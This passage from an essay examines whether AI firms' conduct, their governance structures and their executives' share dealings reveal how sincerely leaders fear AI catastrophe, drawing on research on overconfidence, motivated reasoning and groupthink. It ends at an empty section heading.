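Chief executives rarely decide alone on something as large as delaying a share offering, although newspapers attributed OpenAI's delay to Sam Altman. Directors can overrule a chief executive, investors can withhold money, cloud companies can set terms for supplying computing power, and customers and staff can leave. Jacob Coxon made a similar point about the AI companies, telling NBC that the problem was the institution and not the people, according to Infobae.

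A firm's conduct is weaker evidence of its chief executive's beliefs when the choice is often not his. Suppose an executive who fears a catastrophe would choose a certain precaution 80 percent of the time if the choice were his, and one who doesn't fear it would choose it 20 percent of the time. The precaution would then be four times as likely under the executive who fears a catastrophe. But suppose the choice is his in only three cases out of ten, and in the other seven the firm takes the precaution half the time whatever he thinks. The firm would then take the precaution 59 percent of the time under the executive who fears a catastrophe and 41 percent of the time under the one who doesn't, so it would be only about 1.4 times as likely.

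Fearful executive: 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.59

Unafraid executive: 0.3 × 0.2 + 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.41

The likelihood ratio drops from 4 to about 1.4. An observer who started at 50 percent should now be 59 percent confident that the executive is afraid, instead of 80 percent.

### How a board can act on a view that nobody holds

A firm's decision may not match the opinion of anyone in it. The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit have studied one such problem, the *discursive dilemma*, in which majority votes on the reasons for a decision conflict with the majority vote on the decision itself. Suppose three directors agree that their firm should halt work on a new model if and only if the model is dangerous and a halt would reduce the danger.

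| | Is the model dangerous? | Would a halt reduce the danger? | Should the firm halt? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Director 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Director 2 | Yes | No | No |
| Director 3 | No | Yes | No |
| **Majority** | **Yes** | **Yes** | **No** |

The board has now decided that the model is dangerous, that a halt would help, and that the firm will carry on. No director holds all three positions, and each director's own views are consistent, but the firm looks hypocritical to outsiders.

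If the board voted only on the two reasons and let the conclusion follow, it would halt the model, although two of the three directors think it shouldn't. The same opinions can therefore produce either decision, depending on how the chair puts the question. The chief executive could be any of the three directors. Director 1 wants to stop but was outvoted. Director 2 is afraid but thinks a halt would be useless. Director 3 isn't afraid, though he may have to present the board's warning to the public as his own.

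In 2002 List and Pettit proved that no voting rule can guarantee consistent group judgments if it accepts every consistent set of individual opinions, gives each member equal weight and settles every question by the same method.

If directors answered each of the two questions at random, with yes and no equally likely, 6 of the 64 possible combinations of answers, or about 9 percent, would produce the conflict. For very large boards, the figure approaches 25 percent. Real directors read the same papers and often defer to the chief executive, so the conflict is probably less common in practice. But something similar can happen without any vote when a safety team writes a firm's warnings and a product team sets its release dates.

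### Who ends up running an AI firm

People who would refuse to build AI rarely start AI companies or stay in charge of them. Suppose 1,000 people have the talent to run a frontier AI firm, and half of them seriously fear a catastrophe. If 10 percent of the fearful and 60 percent of the others are willing to build, the willing group contains 50 fearful people and 300 others. The fearful share drops from 50 percent to about 14 percent, though nobody has lied or changed their mind. In this example, sitting executives would be much less worried than equally talented people who stayed out.

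Another filter works in the opposite direction, because people who worry about AI are more likely to enter the field. Anthropic's seven founders left OpenAI in 2020 and set up a company to pursue their vision of AI safety. So an observer can't assume executives as a group are less afraid of AI than other experts.

The 50 fearful people who are willing to build AI all have some reason that the other 450 lack or find too weak, such as unusual values or a belief that their own firm would make things safer. Someone who can't imagine a frightened person building AI may be thinking of the 450.

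This filtering also limits what an observer can learn from the fact that an executive builds AI. If the observer chose to study him because he runs an AI firm, that fact adds nothing, since everyone in such a sample builds AI. The observer needs conduct that differs between executives, such as what they delay or which rules they support.

Founders are also likely to overrate how much good they will do. Suppose a new AI firm would raise the risk of catastrophe by one percentage point, and ten people independently estimate its effect. If their errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of two points, about three of the ten will wrongly conclude that the firm would lower the risk. The most optimistic of them will, on average, expect the risk to fall by about two points, and is also the most likely to found the firm. Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg named this problem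 the *unilateralist's curse*. A founder can therefore be sincere and careful in judging his firm's effect on the risk and still probably be wrong.

### Tracing a decision to a person

To treat a firm's act as evidence about its chief executive, an observer should establish three things.

1. **Who could decide it.** Dario Amodei's September plan includes acts of both kinds. Anthropic could admit outside evaluators on its own authority. Industry limits on the pace of progress would also need the agreement of competitors and an antitrust waiver from the US government, as Infobae explains. The lack of such limits is therefore no evidence that Amodei doesn't want them.
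2. **What refusing would have cost him.** The cost to the executive can differ greatly from the cost to the firm. A billionaire can afford to lose his salary, but dismissal would also end his influence over the technology, which he may value more. If he would have lost his job by refusing, his going along shows little about his beliefs.
3. **Whether he dissented.** An objection in a private email or in board minutes is strong evidence if he made it before anyone knew how the decision would turn out. Silence is much weaker evidence of agreement, because executives commonly defend decisions in public that they opposed in private.

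A firm's act is nearly as informative about its chief executive as a personal act if he could decide alone and could have refused without losing much. If others made the decision and he would have lost his post by resisting, the act provides almost no evidence about him, unless he resisted anyway.

### Control at four firms

Of the four chief executives, Mark Zuckerberg has the firmest control of his company. His special shares carry ten votes each, giving him about 60 percent of Meta's votes with roughly 13 percent of its ownership, so outside shareholders can't remove him. Activists tried for years to raise children's safety at annual meetings, and Meta pushed back until it agreed in August 2026 to pay up to $18 billion to resolve the matter, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*. Since investors can't force Zuckerberg to build AI, Meta's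 work on it is good evidence of what he wants. But he isn't known for predicting catastrophe, so that work doesn't contradict any such warning from him.

On 17 November 2023, four of OpenAI's six directors removed Sam Altman as chief executive, saying he had not been consistently candid with them. They could legally do this because the board governed a nonprofit and didn't answer to investors. Within days, more than 700 of roughly 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, the company's main investor and cloud supplier, which had offered them jobs. Altman returned within five days of his removal, and three of the four directors left the board.

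The directors' legal authority had little force because employees could move elsewhere. That makes Altman harder to dismiss than his formal position suggests, but it doesn't mean he could halt AI development. The employees who defended him expected to sell shares at a valuation of about $86 billion under his leadership, and they could also threaten to leave if a chief executive ordered a halt. The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit, has appointed the company's directors since a restructuring in October 2025. An observer should therefore treat OpenAI's conduct as only partly Altman's.

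Demis Hassabis sold DeepMind to Google in 2014 and runs it as a division. He reports to Sundar Pichai. Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, together hold a majority of the votes in its parent company, Alphabet. In 2021 the Wall Street Journal reported that DeepMind had sought a more independent legal structure for years and that Google had ended the talks. The request looks like dissent, though DeepMind's leaders may have wanted protection from Google's commercial interests or simply more freedom.

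Outlook India reports that Google DeepMind has not endorsed Amodei's call for a slowdown and that Google's leadership continues to emphasize acceleration. Neither fact shows that Hassabis personally opposes slowing down. He can resign, so his staying shows that he prefers running the division to leaving it. But he might prefer that because he is unafraid or because he thinks a successor would be less careful.

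**Anthropic.** Before the listing, Amodei and his six co-founders each held 3.6 or 3.7 percent of the Class A stock, the kind now sold to the public, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. Together they held about a quarter of it. They now also control Founder LLC, a company whose single share carries 50.1 percent of the votes on most shareholder matters. Each founder has one vote on how to use that share, so Amodei needs three of the others, who include his sister Daniela, to agree with him. His own shares carry only 1.6 percent of the total vote.

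Anthropic's founders don't control the whole board. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose five trustees have no financial stake in the company, elects and removes a majority of the directors. Companies such as Amazon and Google, which supply Anthropic with computing power, have less formal influence. Strategic partners mostly hold non-voting stock, according to International Business Times' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident*. They could still press their views as suppliers.

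These arrangements matter when judging a claim that investors made Amodei do something, as Reuters suggested about the 14-day wait. Public shareholders can't outvote the founders, so the threat of being replaced by shareholders is a weaker excuse for Amodei than for most chief executives. The prospectus also warned investors that the company might make decisions against their financial interests. Investors can still apply pressure by selling their shares, which makes it more expensive for the company to raise money and reduces the pay of employees who own stock.

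Anthropic's conduct is therefore better evidence about its founders as a group than about Amodei alone. If he resigned in protest, the other six would keep control of the special share. They would start to lose it only if fewer than three founders remained in Founder LLC for 90 consecutive days, and a 450-day transition would follow.

### What mortgage bankers did with their own money

An executive doesn't need his board's approval to sell his house, so his private dealings may reveal more about his beliefs than his firm's conduct does. Before the American housing crash, Wall Street firms turned risky mortgages into securities, and many people later concluded that the bankers knew the market would collapse and sold the securities anyway. Cheng, Raina and Xiong (2014), in *Wall Street and the Housing Bubble*, tested whether the bankers had protected themselves in their private dealings.

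One study used public records to trace the home purchases and sales of 400 people from the attendance list of a 2006 industry conference, mostly vice presidents and managing directors who dealt in mortgage securities. It compared their transactions with those of 400 stock analysts who didn't cover homebuilders and 400 lawyers who didn't practice real estate law. If the managers had seen the crash coming, they should have sold homes between 2004 and 2006, or at least avoided buying more.

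| Transactions per 100 homeowners | Mortgage securities managers | Stock analysts | Lawyers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bought an extra home or a more expensive one, 2004 | 9.7 | 8.1 | 5.4 |
| The same, 2005 | 12.1 | 7.0 | 8.2 |
| The same, 2006 | 7.3 | 6.5 | 6.2 |
| Sold a home without replacing it, 2004 | 4.0 | 5.0 | 3.4 |
| The same, 2005 | 2.4 | 4.4 | 6.0 |
| The same, 2006 | 3.0 | 4.0 | 1.9 |

The managers did neither. In 2005, they made 6.8 more purchases per 100 homeowners than the analysts, after adjustment for age and for already owning several homes. This was the only clearly statistically significant yearly gap in purchases during the boom. The managers were even bolder, relative to the analysts, in Southern California, where the bubble was larger than in New York. From 2000 to 2010, trading homes instead of keeping the ones they started with lowered the managers' returns by 2.7 percentage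 points more than it lowered the analysts'. Managers who sold mortgage securities did worse than those who bought them, although the public most suspected the sellers of knowing better.

Cheng and colleagues considered several other explanations:

- The managers may have bought homes because they were earning more. Average income among those who bought rose by 37 percent from the years before the boom to the boom itself, against 16 percent for the analysts. But someone who expected a crash should have expected the bonuses to end too, and the managers' purchases were no more modest relative to their incomes than those of the other groups.
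- They may have wanted the homes to live in, whatever happened to prices. But they sold many of them in 2007 and 2008, often after losing their jobs.
- They may have left the risk to their lenders. But they typically borrowed about 80 percent of the price, much like the analysts, and didn't favor states where it is easier to walk away from a mortgage.
- They may have bet against housing elsewhere. Public records don't show a person's other investments, so the study can't rule this out, although such bets were difficult and expensive to make.

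The study is good evidence that the managers as a group didn't foresee a general crash. It doesn't show what they thought of the riskiest mortgages, which they didn't take out themselves, or whether a reasonable person would have foreseen the crash. Their optimism may have come from shared self-deception or an ordinary mistake. This matters for judging AI firms because a firm's conduct can look cynical even when its employees sincerely believe that all is well.

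### Chief executives who hold their options too long

The housing study excluded top executives. *CEO Overconfidence and Corporate Investment* (Malmendier and Tate, 2004) used stock options to study the chief executives of 477 large American companies between 1980 and 1994. An option gives its holder the right to buy a share at a fixed price, usually for ten years. If the fixed price is $100 and the share trades at $167, the holder can make $67 by exercising the option and selling the share.

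A cautious chief executive should usually take such a profit early. His salary, reputation and savings already depend on one company, and he can't sell the option itself or bet against the company's shares. If he keeps waiting, he probably expects the price to rise a lot further. Malmendier and Tate classified chief executives as overconfident by any of three measures:

- They at least twice failed to exercise options in the fifth year that were worth 67 percent more than the fixed price. Of the 113 who had the opportunity, 58 did this.
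- They held an option until its final year. Of 661 chief executives, 85 did so.
- They bought company stock in more years than they sold it during their first five years in the data. Of 158 who were in office long enough to judge, 97 did so.

The 67 percent threshold assumes a particular level of risk aversion and that about two-thirds of a person's wealth is in company stock, so Malmendier and Tate also tried other thresholds.

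Chief executives who waited past the threshold beat the S&P 500 stock index only 46 percent of the time, which counts against the most obvious rival explanation, that they held on because they had inside information about good news to come. A taste for risk or a wish to postpone taxes could explain late exercise, but not the habit of buying more stock. They were not simply neglecting their finances either, since more than two-thirds of those who held an option into its final year had made other trades in the two years before.

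The measure also predicted how these executives invested. A chief executive who thinks the market undervalues his company's shares won't want to sell new ones to pay for investment, so he will invest more when the company has its own cash. Malmendier and Tate found this pattern, especially in companies that depended on issuing shares. *What Is CEO Overconfidence?* later compared the option measure with detailed assessments of chief executives' personalities and found that the measure identified traits traditionally associated with overconfidence.

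The measure is less reliable for judging one person. In *Behavioral CEOs*, Malmendier and Tate (2015) applied it to newer records from two databases. It classified around 40 percent of chief executives as overconfident in each, but the classifications often differed for the same person, with a correlation of only 0.56. The proportion was about twice as high as in the older data, perhaps only because companies had begun granting many more options.

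Even a perfect measure of overconfidence wouldn't show that an AI executive thinks the risk of catastrophe is low. Malmendier and Tate measured executives' confidence in their own ability to raise their company's value. An executive with too much of that confidence could sincerely put the risk at 25 percent and also think that he is the person to reduce it.

### What AI executives' shares could show

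In Anthropic's offering, Amodei sold 3,378,378 shares, worth about $280 million at the offering price of $83. He kept more than 98 percent of his holding, worth almost $20 billion at that price. Someone might take this as proof that he doesn't expect AI to end in disaster.

An executive's decision to keep his company's shares isn't evidence that he thinks extinction is unlikely, because extinction would make every other investment worthless too. Suppose two executives agree that, if humanity survives, an $83 share will be worth $150 in five years and $83 in an index fund will be worth $120. One puts the chance of extinction at zero and prefers the share. The other puts it at 25 percent, which lowers the expected values to $112.50 and $90, so he also prefers the share. Fear of extinction would give him a reason to spend more now, but someone with $280 million can already buy almost anything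 he might want.

Shareholdings are better evidence of what an executive believes about disasters that people would survive. An executive who privately expected his models to cause an accident that ruined his company but spared the wider economy should sell his shares and buy something else. Steady, heavy sales would be some evidence of such a belief. But Anthropic's founders have pledged to give 80 percent of their equity to charity, according to The Straits Times, so they may sell shares to fund those donations. Cheng and colleagues warn that loyalty also affects how people trade their employer's stock, which is one reason they studied homes instead.

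The first sales show especially little about Amodei as an individual, because all seven founders sold the same number of shares. That suggests a common arrangement rather than seven separate judgments about the future. Anthropic's chief financial officer, Krishna Rao, sold none.

Control is another reason to hold shares, and its importance depends on the firm. Zuckerberg would lose votes by selling his special shares, so he might keep them even if he expected the price to fall. Amodei's vote in Founder LLC doesn't depend on how many shares he owns, so he could sell much of his stock and keep most of his influence. His future choices to hold or sell will therefore be somewhat better evidence of his beliefs than Zuckerberg's. Altman told the US Senate in 2023 that he owned no equity in OpenAI, so observers had no such choices to study.

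Researchers can't yet apply the option test to Anthropic's founders. Each has about 2.2 million options, but the company was founded in 2021, so no ten-year option can enter its final year before 2030.

The housing study would be easier to copy. Researchers could compare several hundred AI employees with engineers on similar pay at other technology companies, to see who takes out long mortgages or saves for retirement. The results would be hard to interpret, because people have little reason to save whether they expect AI to kill everyone by 2035 or to make everyone rich. Researchers might also learn something about the average employee from a difference between the groups, but nothing about the chief executive.

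## Allowing for compartmentalization and motivated reasoning

A chief executive with full control of his firm can still act against what he says he believes. It is tempting to call this lying, but there are other possibilities. Suppose the market trader tells her neighbor that there is a 30 percent chance of rain, then leaves her tarpaulin at home, although her goods are delicate and the tarpaulin is light. She could be in any of four states:

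- **Lying.** She thinks rain is unlikely and wants to scare the neighbor away from the market.
- **Belief bent by interest.** She means what she says about the rain. But the tarpaulin is a nuisance to carry, so she has talked herself into thinking that her corner of the market stays dry. This is *motivated reasoning*, which means weighing evidence so as to reach a conclusion one wants.
- **Compartmentalization.** She believes it may rain and would say so again, but the thought never crossed her mind while she was packing.
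- **Weakness of will.** She thought about the tarpaulin, decided she ought to bring it, and didn't bother.

An executive who puts the risk of catastrophe at 25 percent and neglects precautions that such a risk seems to warrant could be in any of the same states. His conduct looks the same in each case, but other things about him should differ.

| State | What he says in private | Choices he makes without an audience in mind | How he reacts to a challenge |
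|---|---|---|---|
| Lying | Sounds less worried than in public | Fit a lower risk | Changes his answer to suit the listener |
| Belief bent by interest | Says what he says in public | Fit his stated beliefs, including the convenient ones | Argues back, and is harder on unwelcome evidence than on welcome evidence |
| Compartmentalization | Voices fear when the subject comes up | Ignore the risk when nothing reminds him of it | Is taken aback, and may change his plans |
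| Weakness of will | Admits he should be acting differently | Include attempts to restrain himself | Agrees, and carries on |

If the executive is instead lying by claiming less fear than he has, he should sound more worried in private. These are only tendencies, because a careful liar will keep up the story with his friends, and a man with good reasons for what he is doing will also argue back.

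Weakness of will is the hardest of the four to recognize, because people in a race behave similarly. According to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026), AI executives and researchers are urging governments, rivals and outside institutions to impose restraint on the whole field. An executive might want regulators to step in because he doesn't trust himself to hold back, or because stopping alone would achieve little. In the first case he should welcome a rule that bound only him, while in the second he would want it to bind his rivals too.

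### One person with two credences

In *Logic for Equivocators* (1982), the philosopher David Lewis described once holding three beliefs that can't all be true: that Nassau Street in Princeton ran roughly east to west, that the nearby railroad ran roughly north to south, and that the two were roughly parallel. He denied ever believing the contradiction. He said that his beliefs were broken into fragments, that different fragments guided him in different situations, and that they never all came into play at once. When he put them together, he concluded that both ran roughly northeast to southwest.

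Andy Egan argued in 2008 that fragmentation may even be useful, because people absorb some false beliefs automatically and a false belief does less damage if it stays in one fragment. Adam Elga and Agustín Rayo have proposed describing a mind by listing which information is available to it for which purpose. For example, someone may be unable to think of an English word that ends in "mt" and yet immediately confirm that "dreamt" is a word. Saying simply that she has the information or that she lacks it would be misleading.

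An executive could have different credences for different purposes. He might tell an interviewer that the risk of catastrophe is 25 percent, but set next year's computing budget as if it were 2 percent. This raises the question of which figure he really believes.

Frank Ramsey, who proposed measuring beliefs by bets, also described a belief as a map by which we steer. On this view, the 2 percent estimate counts as the executive's belief because it guides his work. The 25 percent estimate may count too, if it guides him when he signs open letters, hires safety researchers or decides what to tell his children. If both count, there is no further fact about which is his real belief. Averaging them to 13.5 percent would be the worst answer, because that figure doesn't describe him in any situation.

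An observer should therefore choose the figure that suits his question. To predict the next budget, he needs the 2 percent. A senator who wants evidence about the danger would usually do better with the 25 percent, if the executive arrived at it by thinking about the danger. But the executive may know things while planning that he forgets in interviews, such as how often his engineers have fixed a frightening fault. If he put the two sets of beliefs together, he might, rather than stop building, lower his 25 percent or settle on a third figure, as Lewis did with the street.

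In September 2026, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote that the idea of racing at all costs "seems absurd once one internalizes the seriousness of the stakes," in a passage that Axios quotes. His wording suggests that someone can know the stakes without internalizing them. Jacob Coxon said much the same about many people at OpenAI.

However, compartmentalization is a better explanation for an engineer who seldom thinks about catastrophe than for a chief executive. Journalists keep asking chief executives why they build something they fear, and Dario Amodei has published two long essays that address the question. Someone who defends his conduct that often has thought about how his work fits with his belief. He may have reasoned badly, but then the problem is more likely to be motivated reasoning.

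### How interest bends a judgment

The best evidence that interests can distort sincere beliefs comes from experiments that Linda Babcock, George Loewenstein and their colleagues published between 1993 and 1997. They gave students 27 pages of material from a real Texas case in which an injured motorcyclist had sued a driver for $100,000, and randomly assigned each student to one side. Before negotiating, students privately wrote down what they considered a fair settlement and guessed what the judge had awarded, with a bonus for guesses within $5,000. Pairs who were slow to settle lost money to legal costs.

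The students playing the motorcyclist guessed an award $14,527 higher, on average, than those playing the driver, and their idea of a fair settlement was $17,709 higher. They weren't exaggerating to gain an advantage, since the other side never saw the guesses and a dishonest guess would have cost them the bonus.

The researchers then varied when the students learned their roles. When students learned them before reading the file, their guesses about the judge's award differed by $18,555, and 28 percent of pairs failed to settle. When they learned them afterward, the gap was $6,936 and only 6 percent failed. Someone who wanted to shade his answer could have done so in either case, so the bias must have come mostly from how the students read the evidence once they knew what they wanted it to show.

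Warning students about the bias didn't reduce it, because they expected it to affect only their opponents. Having them list the weaknesses of their own case reduced the bias, shrinking the gap from $21,783 to $4,674 and lowering the share of pairs who failed to settle from 35 percent to 4 percent.

AI executives have far more at stake than these students, more ambiguous evidence, and years to interpret it. But the experiments don't show which of an executive's beliefs his interests would distort. *Groupthink* (Bénabou, 2013) reviews studies in which people learned how they ranked for intelligence or looks. They adjusted their opinions too little after bad news, and some paid to avoid learning their exact rank. Both effects disappeared when the experimenters assigned ranks at random, so that a low rank didn't reflect on the person.

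This suggests that an executive is most likely to fool himself about his own role. The executive who puts the risk at 25 percent with his firm in the race and 22 percent without it has a reason to leave. If self-regard raised the second figure by just four points, to 26, he would have a reason to stay, and his stated 25 percent wouldn't change. An observer who checks only the catastrophe estimate for motivated reasoning would miss this error.

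The exercise that helped the students could also be used to test an executive. He could list the strongest reasons for thinking his firm makes the danger worse before he says whether it does. Amodei has partly done this by conceding that being ahead accelerates the field. That is modest evidence that he has looked at both sides, though he goes on to argue that the benefits are greater.

### Workers who come to believe that a dangerous job is safe

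In *The Economic Consequences of Cognitive Dissonance* (1982), the economists George Akerlof and William Dickens modeled how people could benefit from deceiving themselves. As FEE summarizes it, workers take hazardous jobs for the higher wages, persuade themselves that the jobs are safe, and then don't buy the available safety equipment. The model makes three assumptions. People care about what they believe as well as what happens. They have some control over their beliefs, partly because they can choose their sources of information. And a belief, once adopted, tends to last.

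Suppose a worker has a 10 percent chance of an accident in his second year, and an accident would cost him 1,000. Equipment that prevents it will go on sale that year for 80. If he admits the danger, he will spend the first year worrying, which is as bad for him as losing 50.

Admit the danger: 50 (worry) + 80 (equipment) = 130

Believe the job is safe: 0.1 × 1,000 (expected accident) = 100

The worker is better off believing that the job is safe, even though the safety equipment is worth buying. If the law required him to buy it, he would pay only 80 and could still believe whatever he liked. Akerlof and Dickens concluded that safety laws can help workers who would never ask for them.

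Akerlof and Dickens's model is a poor fit for an executive who says that his work might kill everyone, because the worker in their model would tell an interviewer that the danger is exaggerated. The model better explains an executive who is calm about the danger. It could still fit a frightened one if he has found comfort in a different belief, for example that his safety team will solve the problem in time.

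Real workers are less deluded than the worker in the model. Viscusi and O'Conner (1984), in *Adaptive Responses to Chemical Labeling*, cite an earlier finding that workers in more dangerous industries tended to think their jobs were more dangerous, and that those who saw a risk received extra pay for it. Workers in high-risk jobs often start without fully understanding the danger, learn from experience, and quit if that experience is bad enough.

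But workers do underrate some dangers. *How Can Behavioral Economics Inform Research on Workplace Injuries?* (Seabury, Reville and colleagues, 2005) describes research in which construction workers tended to overestimate the risks of unfamiliar tasks and underestimate those of routine ones. Railway workers who couple and uncouple cars made the same mistake. In a survey of 915 people on Norwegian oil platforms, workers associated risk mostly with disasters and major accidents, and seldom with their ordinary duties. Motivated reasoning could explain this, but so could habit, because a danger that people meet every day without harm comes to seem ordinary. AI developers have launched one model after another without a catastrophe, and may have grown used to the risk without wanting to. They may also look calm as a group because worried colleagues have left.

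The evidence for the psychology behind the model has also weakened. *Cognitive dissonance* is the discomfort that people supposedly feel when they act against their beliefs, and relieve by changing those beliefs. In a standard experiment, students write an essay against their own opinion, and only some are free to refuse. The theory predicts that those students will move further toward the essay's position than the rest, since they can't blame anyone else for writing it. David Vaidis, Willem Sleegers and colleagues repeated the experiment in 39 laboratories with 4,898 participants and reported in 2024 that the freedom to refuse made no significant difference to how far opinions moved.

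In the study, students who wrote essays arguing against their own opinion did end up closer to the essay's position than students who wrote about something neutral. So arguing for a position may change a person's mind even if dissonance isn't the reason, perhaps because the person has to think of arguments for it. This could also happen to a chief executive, who spends much of the year arguing to investors, recruits and legislators that his company should exist.

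### When denial spreads through a firm

Roland Bénabou's model in *Groupthink* shows when colleagues make it easier or harder for a person to face bad news. People in the model feel pleasure or dread when they think about the future, and they can either accept bad news or put it out of their minds.

Suppose a firm's project will be worth 10 to each employee if the technology is safe, and −10 if it isn't and everyone keeps working on it. Each employee's own work produces 40 percent of his gain or loss, and his colleagues' work produces 60 percent. Working reduces his payoff by 1. Everyone starts out 80 percent confident that the technology is safe. While they wait to find out, each unit of expected gain or loss brings 0.45 units of pleasure or dread. Then they all see evidence that it isn't safe.

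An employee who ignores the evidence will keep working, which lowers his payoff by 5, with 1 from the effort and 4 from the harm his own work does him. Whether the comfort of ignoring the evidence is worth that loss depends on his colleagues.

| | Colleagues accept the news and stop | Colleagues ignore the news and carry on |
|---|---|---|
| His feelings if he accepts it | 0 | −2.7 (dread) |
| His feelings if he ignores it | 4.5 (hope) | 2.7 (hope) |
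| Comfort gained by ignoring it | 4.5 | 5.4 |
| Cost of ignoring it | 5 | 5 |
| What he does | accepts it | ignores it |

If someone's colleagues stop after bad news about their project, he can bear the truth because the project comes to nothing. If they carry on, accepting the news means facing the harm they are about to do him, so ignoring it becomes worthwhile. His hope is weaker in that case, at only 80 percent confidence, because he knows his group ignores bad news. The same people with the same evidence can therefore all end up facing the facts or all denying them. Bénabou calls this "Mutually Assured Delusion."

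Denial is contagious only when colleagues' persistence does harm. It is easier to be realistic in a sports team, where other people's optimism helps everyone. Bénabou concludes that the firms most at risk have staff with few ways out and use new, complex technology that is usually profitable but has a small chance of being disastrous. AI firms fit this description well, since a researcher who resigns would still live with the consequences if AI went wrong.

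In Bénabou's model, both realism and denial tend to spread downward, because a manager's mistakes can cost workers their jobs, while workers' mistakes harm the manager less. The space shuttle program is a famous case of denial at the top. The physicist Richard Feynman, who investigated the loss of *Challenger*, found that working engineers put the chance of losing a shuttle at roughly 1 in 100, while management put it at 1 in 100,000, according to the opening of an earlier draft, Bénabou (2008).

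Samuel Marks has remarked that concern about the danger rises with seniority at AI companies. If he is right, senior staff aren't reassuring everyone else about it, although they might still be spreading a comforting belief about their own company. Employees' fears are also weaker evidence if the employees adopted them from their leaders.

A company's treatment of dissenters is another clue. Bénabou explains that organizations benefit from protecting whistleblowers and appointing devil's advocates before bad news arrives, because everyone may later prefer to silence the person who brings it. Evan Hubinger publicly said that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence, which suggests that the company tolerates frankness about the danger. Its treatment of an employee who argues in a meeting that the company should stop would be more informative.

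Bénabou acknowledged in 2013 that nobody had formally studied motivated thinking at the level of a whole firm. The evidence came from case studies and official inquiries, which usually follow disasters. Many firms that ignored similar warnings but avoided disaster have never faced an inquiry.

### Moral disengagement and doubling

The psychologist Albert Bandura used the term *moral disengagement* for the process by which people do things that their own standards forbid. *AI virtues* (2020) lists its main techniques and warns that people in the AI field may use them. People justify harm as a means to a higher end, give it a milder name, spread the responsibility over a larger group, compare themselves with someone worse, or avoid learning about the consequences.

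An AI executive's version of each is easy to find: AI will cure diseases, others would build it anyway, and our rivals are less careful. One participant interviewed for *Method, Mind, and Morality* (2026) gave an unusually frank example of avoidance, saying they "switch off completely" at words like "catastrophic." Developers interviewed for *Ethically Aligned Design of Autonomous Systems* (2019) left users with the main responsibility for harm, however responsible the developers themselves were.

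But every item on the list can also be a sound argument, as when an executive says that a worse company would take the firm's place and is right. Bandura's categories describe the form an excuse takes, so an observer has to check the facts to find out whether a particular argument is an excuse. The best sign of disengagement is that the speaker hasn't checked the facts himself, for example if he cites careless rivals but can't name them.

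Another limitation of the research on dangerous or lethal work is that a single survey can't show whether people's attitudes came from the job or preceded it. Michael Osofsky, Bandura and Philip Zimbardo surveyed staff at three prisons in the American South and reported in 2005 that members of execution teams showed the most moral disengagement, while staff who comforted the condemned and their families showed little. The executioners may have adopted these attitudes to cope with the work, or they may have already held them and volunteered or stayed for that reason.

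The psychiatrist Robert Jay Lifton proposed a more extreme division in *The Nazi Doctors* (1986). In *doubling*, a person forms a second self that functions as a whole, with its own standards. Lifton argued that this allowed a doctor at Auschwitz to select prisoners for death and still be an affectionate father at home. Lifton and Eric Markusen later applied the idea to people who designed nuclear weapons and planned their use.

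Doubling resembles compartmentalization but covers a person's conscience as well as his beliefs. Lifton's account of it is weak evidence about AI executives. Decades after the war, he interviewed 29 men who had been prominent in Nazi medicine, and they had strong reasons to portray their crimes as the work of another self. He had no comparison group to show how often people lead similarly divided lives without doing harm. Someone who is strict at work and gentle at home hasn't necessarily doubled, and nobody has published a test that an observer could use to identify doubling in an executive.

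### What AI developers say in private

What executives say in private is the most direct evidence on whether they exaggerate their fear. Coxon claims that many of them express more fear in private than in the press. Axios wrote in July 2026 that people building the technology speak bluntly in private and more carefully in public.

If this is right, these executives aren't inventing their fear. But the strength of such a report as evidence depends on how reliable the reporter is. Suppose half of sincere executives would voice more fear in private than in public, but only 5 percent of those who exaggerate would. Hearing an executive do this firsthand would multiply the odds of sincerity by ten. Now suppose Coxon would report such private fear 90 percent of the time when it was voiced, and 20 percent of the time when it wasn't, because he misunderstood a remark or generalized from a few people.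 His report would multiply the odds by only about 2.3.

Sincere executive: 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.55

Exaggerating executive: 0.05 × 0.9 + 0.95 × 0.2 = 0.235

Coxon's report would then favor sincerity by only 2.3 to one. He also named no executive and quoted no conversation. The journalist Taylor Lorenz complained in Fortune (2026) that he had offered no "actual proof and receipts." She was asking about negligence, but he gave no proof for his claim about private fear either.

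Interviews from a year before the controversy give some independent support. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) spoke to 25 researchers in August and September 2025. Seven worked at frontier AI companies and four had done so before. Twenty of the 25 considered AI that automates AI research one of the most severe and urgent risks. All the participants at frontier companies said their colleagues regularly discussed it. One said that leaders "talk openly" about these worries and "bring them up on their own." Another said that such discussions were "encouraged by the top," even among people who didn't believe in human-level AI.

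An executive who had invented his fear for investors would risk being caught out if he raised it unprompted with his own researchers, but he might still have some reason to do so, even in a company meeting closed to the press. Participants at the labs told Field and colleagues that "deep believers" often join the labs from academia, and a leader who wants to recruit and keep such people may find it useful to sound like one.

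The study is also small. Field and colleagues invited 182 people and only 25 agreed, and those with strong views may have been more willing to talk. They interviewed researchers instead of executives and didn't compare their private and public statements. An anonymous survey of staff at every frontier company, with a known response rate, would be better evidence. The open letter that 1,224 employees signed in July 2026 can't replace such a survey, because the signatories selected themselves and signed a text somebody else had written.

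The gap between private and public talk may also be narrower than Coxon's remark suggests. Amodei has discussed the danger openly. A review of AI companies' public statements by the Future of Life Institute (2025), a group that campaigns on AI risk, quotes him warning of threats to "the lives of millions of people."

Private fear is evidence against lying, at least against exaggeration, but it doesn't distinguish between the other three states, because an executive in any of them would admit to being afraid. To tell them apart, an observer needs to know whether the fear affects the work. Interviewers for *The Perils of Agency* (2026) asked developers of AI agents to recall a recent product discussion about a risk and to explain how they had defined the risk and how it related to their product. An executive could answer the same questions about his last three budget meetings. If catastrophe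 never came up, he is probably compartmentalizing. If it came up but was always dismissed with a convenient argument, motivated reasoning is more likely. If everyone agreed that the firm should slow down and nobody did anything, the explanation may be weakness of will, or a race that the firm couldn't leave.

### A charge that anyone can make

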